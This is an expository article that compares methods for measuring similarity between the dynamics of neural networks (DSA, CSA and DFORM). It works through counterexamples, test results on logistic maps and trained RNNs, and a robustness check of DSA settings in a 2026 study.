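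Godara and colleagues explain the general problem in terms of measurements. A measurement assigns a number to every state, such as one unit's activity or its square. Applying the rule $f$ for one step turns the measurement $u(x)$ into $u(f(x))$. This operation on measurements, called the Koopman operator, is linear even when $f$ is not, and DSA's fitted matrix approximates it. Collect the measurements of the first system in a vector $\Phi(x)$ and those of the second in $\Psi(y)$, with

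$$\Phi(f(x)) = F\,\Phi(x), \qquad \Psi(g(y)) = G\,\Psi(y).$$

A relabelling $\varphi$ turns every measurement of the second system into a measurement of the first, $\Psi(\varphi(x)) = P\,\Phi(x)$. If $\varphi$ is a conjugacy, then

$$GP\,\Phi(x) = \Psi(g(\varphi(x))) = \Psi(\varphi(f(x))) = PF\,\Phi(x),$$

and so $GP = PF$. The relabelling determines $P$. DSA instead searches over all rotations and reflections, and that set is wrong in two ways.

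It leaves out many valid relabellings. If the measurements are orthonormal, $P$ is a rotation or reflection only when $\varphi$ preserves the weight that the comparison gives to each region of state space. With uniform weights, the reflection $x \mapsto -x$ meets this condition but $x \mapsto 2x$ does not. If the weights come from the recordings, and the second recording contains the relabelled states of the first, the condition holds. A suitable rotation then exists if the fit includes enough measurements to describe both systems fully. This probably helped DSA with the bent rings, which were relabelled copies of the same activity, but the condition may not hold for two separately trained networks.

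The set also includes rotations that do not correspond to any relabelling. Relabelling the states never changes a measurement that equals 1 at every state, but a rotation can turn it into one that varies across states. These rotations can therefore produce false positives, and Godara and colleagues give an example that does not depend on approximation error.

In the first system in their example, a state is a sequence of zeros and ones that continues forever in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. The second system does the same with three symbols. These are Bernoulli shifts, which model endless tosses of a coin and of a three-sided die. After one step, a measurement that depends on the symbols at certain positions becomes the same measurement at the neighbouring positions, and repeating the step produces an endless chain of measurements. Apart from constants,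 all measurements in both systems can be built from such chains, and both systems have the same infinite number of them. Matching the chains link by link gives a rotation that aligns the two Koopman operators exactly.

Yet the systems are not conjugate. A conjugacy matches repeating sequences with repeating sequences, and the number that repeat every $n$ places is $2^n$ in the first system and $3^n$ in the second. For $n = 1$, that means two fixed points against three. (Godara and colleagues also add a bit that never changes, which doubles both counts.)

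The same failure occurs with a finite recording. Suppose we record only the current symbol, with all symbols equally likely, and stack it with a few past ones. These symbols carry no information about the next one, so in both systems the best linear rule shifts the old symbols along and predicts the average for the new one. After scaling, the two fitted matrices are identical, so the DSA distance is 0.

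### Searching over relabellings instead

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which restricts the search to alignments that a relabelling could produce. The analyst chooses a family of candidates $\varphi_\theta$. For each one, a regression on sample states estimates the matrix $P_\theta$, and the distance is the smallest remaining mismatch:

$$d_{\text{CSA}} = \inf_\theta \frac{\|P_\theta F - G P_\theta\|_F}{\|P_\theta\|_F}.$$

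For the rescaled pair, let the measurements be the two coordinates and let $\varphi_\theta$ multiply the first coordinate by $\theta$. The distance is then 0 at $\theta = 10$. If the family contained only rotations and reflections, the distance would be 0.62.

The first tests used the logistic map, $f_k(x) = kx(1-x)$, at ten values of $k$ from 2, where the state settles at one point, to 4, where it is chaotic. For each measure, Godara and colleagues made a reference table of distances between all pairs of maps, with both maps in a pair described in the same way. They then changed the description of one map in each pair and recomputed the table. A measure that responds only to the dynamics should give the same distances as in its reference table.

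In one test they relabelled the states on one side with $\varphi_\theta(x) = x + \theta\sin(\pi x)$. As $\theta$ grew to 0.3, DSA's correlation with its reference fell below 0.5, while CSA's stayed close to 1. CSA also recovered the value of $\theta$. In another test, the system and its states were the same on both sides, but the measurements were sine and cosine waves on one side and polynomials on the other. The correlation was 0.67 for DSA and 0.98 for CSA, so DSA's error in this test came entirely from the choice of measurements.

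The reference tables are stricter than topological conjugacy. For $k$ between 2 and 3, the state approaches its resting point by jumping from one side of it to the other. All maps in this range, including four of the ten in the test, are topologically conjugate. They settle at different speeds, however, and the banded pattern of the tables suggests that both measures distinguish them. A good correlation therefore shows that a measure is stable under a change of description, but not that it identifies conjugacy.

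DSA normally builds its measurements from past states, so Godara and colleagues also ran a test with delays. They used two systems in which a single variable moved towards ½. Each step multiplied its distance from ½ by 0.5 in one system and by 0.8 in the other. They made a twin of each system through a smooth relabelling with ripples of adjustable number and size. The fits used 100 delays and a rank of 20. CSA distances between the twins never exceeded about 0.08. DSA distances, divided by $\sqrt{20}$ for the comparison, were 0 without ripples and rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 with them.

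A simpler bend shows why this happens. Suppose $y$ halves at every step, and we record $y$ in one system and $y + y^3$ in its twin. The first recording contains only a term that shrinks by a factor of 0.5 per step, while the second also contains $y^3$, which shrinks by a factor of 0.125. A linear rule needs an extra eigenvalue to reproduce the second recording, so no invertible matrix can turn one fitted rule into the other. Allowing DSA to stretch as well as rotate would not solve the problem. CSA does not require $P_\theta$ to have an inverse, so it can still give such a pair a small distance.

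The size of the gap is less certain. In this test, Godara and colleagues fitted the next-step matrices to coordinates that kept their original variances. Standard DSA equalises the variances, so their figures may overstate the distances it would give. They reported only conjugate pairs in this test, so it could not reveal false positives.

More importantly, in every test they gave CSA a family of relabellings that contained the true one. They did this to isolate the effect of restricting the alignment, and they describe CSA as a template, not a finished method. Nobody knows the right family for two trained networks. Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks as flexible candidates but have not tested them. With delays, CSA also requires the rule itself, because it must compute future states from new starting points.

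A very flexible family creates the opposite danger. Suppose that one system halves its state at every step and the other doubles it, and that the measurements are the constant 1 and the state. The next-step matrices are diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.5 in the first system and 1 and 2 in the second. The relabelling $y = \varepsilon x$ gives

$$d = \frac{1.5\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}},$$

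which is 0.015 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and approaches 0 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. By squeezing all the states of one system into a tiny region around the other's fixed point, CSA could match decay with explosive growth. The family has to exclude such extreme relabellings. The families in the published tests did, because they kept the ends of the interval in place.

### Networks that learned parts of a task

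These counterexamples show that DSA can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong on networks that researchers train. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* approaches that question by controlling what each network has learned. It builds on a finding by Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo that networks solve a compound task by combining the dynamics they learned for its parts.

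In the compound task, a network receives two noisy signals and, after a delay, picks the weaker one. The three subtasks are picking the stronger signal, picking the weaker signal, and picking the stronger signal after a delay. The researchers trained 72 networks under each of several schedules, with two architectures and various nonlinear functions, sizes and training settings. They measured each network's distance from a reference network that had the same settings and had learned the compound task freely.

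They expected untrained networks to be furthest from the reference, networks that had learned only some subtasks to be closer, and networks that had learned all three to be closest. They had no firm expectation for networks that learned the compound task through their input weights alone. The table shows p-values for the difference between each group and the networks that had learned all three subtasks before their recurrent weights were frozen.

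| Training schedule | DSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Compound task, input weights only | 0.0003 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Some subtasks, then compound task with input weights only | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| All subtasks, then compound task with all weights | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

DSA produced the expected order, while CKA and Procrustes did not even separate untrained networks from trained ones. When networks were compared during training, pairs with a larger difference in accuracy tended to have a larger DSA distance, although accuracy accounted for only about an eighth of the variation. For CKA and Procrustes, the relation was very weak and in the opposite direction.

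This is useful evidence that DSA can detect learned dynamics that the two geometric measures miss. It is less exact than the tests on built systems, because the expected order comes from an analysis of other networks. The most demanding comparison, between some subtasks and all of them, also gave the weakest result. It was borderline for gated networks alone (p = 0.046) and not significant for the simpler recurrent networks (p = 0.22). The geometric measures also reflected differences in training in at least one analysis. When the researchers compared all the schedules with one another, the share of tasks that two networks had in common explained 52% of the variation in DSA distances, compared with 40% for Procrustes and 30% for CKA.

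The recordings covered only the 200 steps in which the signals were present, so the comparison left out the delay period, when the networks had to hold a decision. DSA used 33 delays spaced six steps apart, so each stack of states spanned 193 of the 200 steps and each trial supplied only eight stacks. The researchers chose these settings on simulations of the Lorenz system, a standard test system with three variables, where DSA had only a slight advantage. They kept the same settings for the networks, which at least avoids tuning DSA to produce the expected order. They report that other settings changed the numbers but not the pattern.

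In the same test, untrained networks using Mamba, a state-space architecture, were about as close to the reference as fully pretrained ones when measured by DSA. CKA and Procrustes, however, separated the two groups, with p-values near 10⁻²⁶. The researchers suggest that Mamba hardly changes its recurrent dynamics on such simple tasks and learns mainly in its output layers. That would fit both results if training had changed the shape of the states but not the rule. But DSA could also have missed a real change in the rule, and deciding between these explanations would require an independent analysis of the dynamics.

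### Learning the relabelling itself

Chen and colleagues dispense with fitted linear rules. Their method, DFORM, works directly on two flow fields, $\dot x = f(x)$ and $\dot y = g(y)$, and learns a smooth relabelling $\varphi$ with a smooth inverse. At each sampled state it carries the first system's arrow over into the second system's space, $v = \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x}f(x)$, and compares directions at $y = \varphi(x)$:

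$$J = \frac{1}{n}\left\| \frac{v}{\|v\|} - \frac{g(y)}{\|g(y)\|} \right\|^2 = \frac{2}{n}\,(1 - \cos\alpha),$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two arrows. Training minimises the average of this loss plus the corresponding loss for arrows carried the other way. The final score is the smaller of the two average cosines, so 1 means that every arrow lines up.

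The relabelling consists of a linear map followed by a smooth deformation, which a small neural network generates as a flow. Running the flow backwards inverts the deformation. A penalty keeps the deformation small, so that the linear map accounts for most of the relabelling.

Because the loss divides each arrow by its length, it ignores speed. The systems $\dot x = -x$ and $\dot y = -0.001y$ score 1 without any relabelling, even though the first loses 63% of a stored value in one unit of time and the second takes 1,000 units to lose as much. That difference may determine whether a memory network can do its task. Chen and colleagues also provide a version that keeps the lengths, and recommend it for continuous attractors and slow dynamics.

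Their tests again used systems with known relations. When two linear systems differed by an invertible linear map, the learned map aligned their arrows with an average cosine above 0.95, even in 128 dimensions. For two versions of the Van der Pol oscillator, whose cycles are equivalent but differ in shape, the cosine was 0.904 with a linear map and 0.971 with the full method. In recurrent networks that differed by a linear map, the best of five training runs generally matched the stable fixed points well. Some other runs matched the flow near the origin almost perfectly but put the fixed points in the wrong places.

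Those failures occur because the solution is not unique. Near the origin the flow is almost linear, and many maps align two linear flows equally well, but only some of them also match the fixed points further out. Chen and colleagues argue that this ambiguity affects any method based on an inexact linear approximation, including DSA. With DFORM, the analyst can at least detect the ambiguity by checking the relabelling it returns.

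However, systems that are not equivalent can still get a high similarity score. Chen and colleagues compared a line attractor with altered versions that had one or two stable points. The line attractor scored as quite similar to both, although it is equivalent to neither. The researchers see this as a merit, since the systems behave alike for a while.

The score also depends on where the analyst samples the states. For example, the switch $\dot x = x - x^3$ has two resting points with an unstable point between them, while the system $\dot y = -y$ has a single stable point. The best relabelling places that stable point on one of the switch's resting points, so the arrows disagree only between the other resting point and the unstable point. If the samples are spread evenly between −3 and 3 in both systems, the highest possible score is 0.67. If they are spread evenly between −10 and 10, it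 is 0.90, because most of the samples lie far out, where both flows point inwards. Chen and colleagues recommend sampling the states that a model visits in normal operation. This reduces the problem, but the score then depends again on what the network happens to do.

DFORM also has practical limits. Like MSA, it needs a differentiable model, although Chen and colleagues expect that it could learn from recorded states and velocities. Both systems must have the same number of dimensions, unless the analyst is only looking for a simpler template inside a larger network. Inputs can be constant or change in steps, but the method does not yet handle inputs that vary continuously. Aligning two 100-dimensional systems took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, aligning all 28,680 pairs of the 240 flip-flop networks in the DSA experiment would take more than a year, even without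 repeated runs.

### Checking the settings in a current study

DSA remains in use despite these problems, and how much researchers can conclude from it depends on how they use it. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 43 tasks that required comparing objects seen at different times. Some received symbolic descriptions of the objects, and others received images processed by a pretrained vision model. The networks trained on images made more human-like errors, and the researchers wanted to know whether these networks' recurrent dynamics were responsible.

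They froze the recurrent weights of a network trained on symbols and retrained its input and output layers on images. This hybrid network's responses correlated with people's at 0.446, compared with 0.452 for networks trained on images throughout. With untrained recurrent weights, the correlation was 0.274.

They then used DSA to test whether the hybrid also had similar dynamics. As a baseline, they measured the distances between image-trained networks that differed only in their random seed. The hybrid's distance from these networks was within that baseline, while the networks with untrained recurrent weights were much further away. The comparison with untrained weights helps rule out similarity that comes only from the shared images.

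Each trial had only six frames, so a fit with two delays had four transitions per trial. Bai and colleagues used a rank of 3 and repeated the analysis in 19 configurations. Eight changed only the numerical search or its random seed, which altered no conclusion. The table covers the other 11, with the standard configuration counted in the first row.

| Setting varied | Hybrid within the baseline | Untrained weights further away than the hybrid |
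|---|---|---|
| Number of principal components, 2 to 50 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Delays, 1 or 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Rank, 2 or 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Distance between the fitted rules | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The hybrid no longer fell within the baseline when the analysis used two principal components, three delays or a rank of 2. In these settings, its excess over the baseline was 21–60% of the excess for untrained weights, compared with 11% in the standard configuration. The claim that the hybrid resembles image-trained networks more than untrained weights do is therefore fairly robust, but whether it can be distinguished from those networks depends on the settings. Bai and colleagues also note that "within the baseline" means only that a test across 12 tasks found no significant excess, which is not evidence that the dynamics are equivalent.
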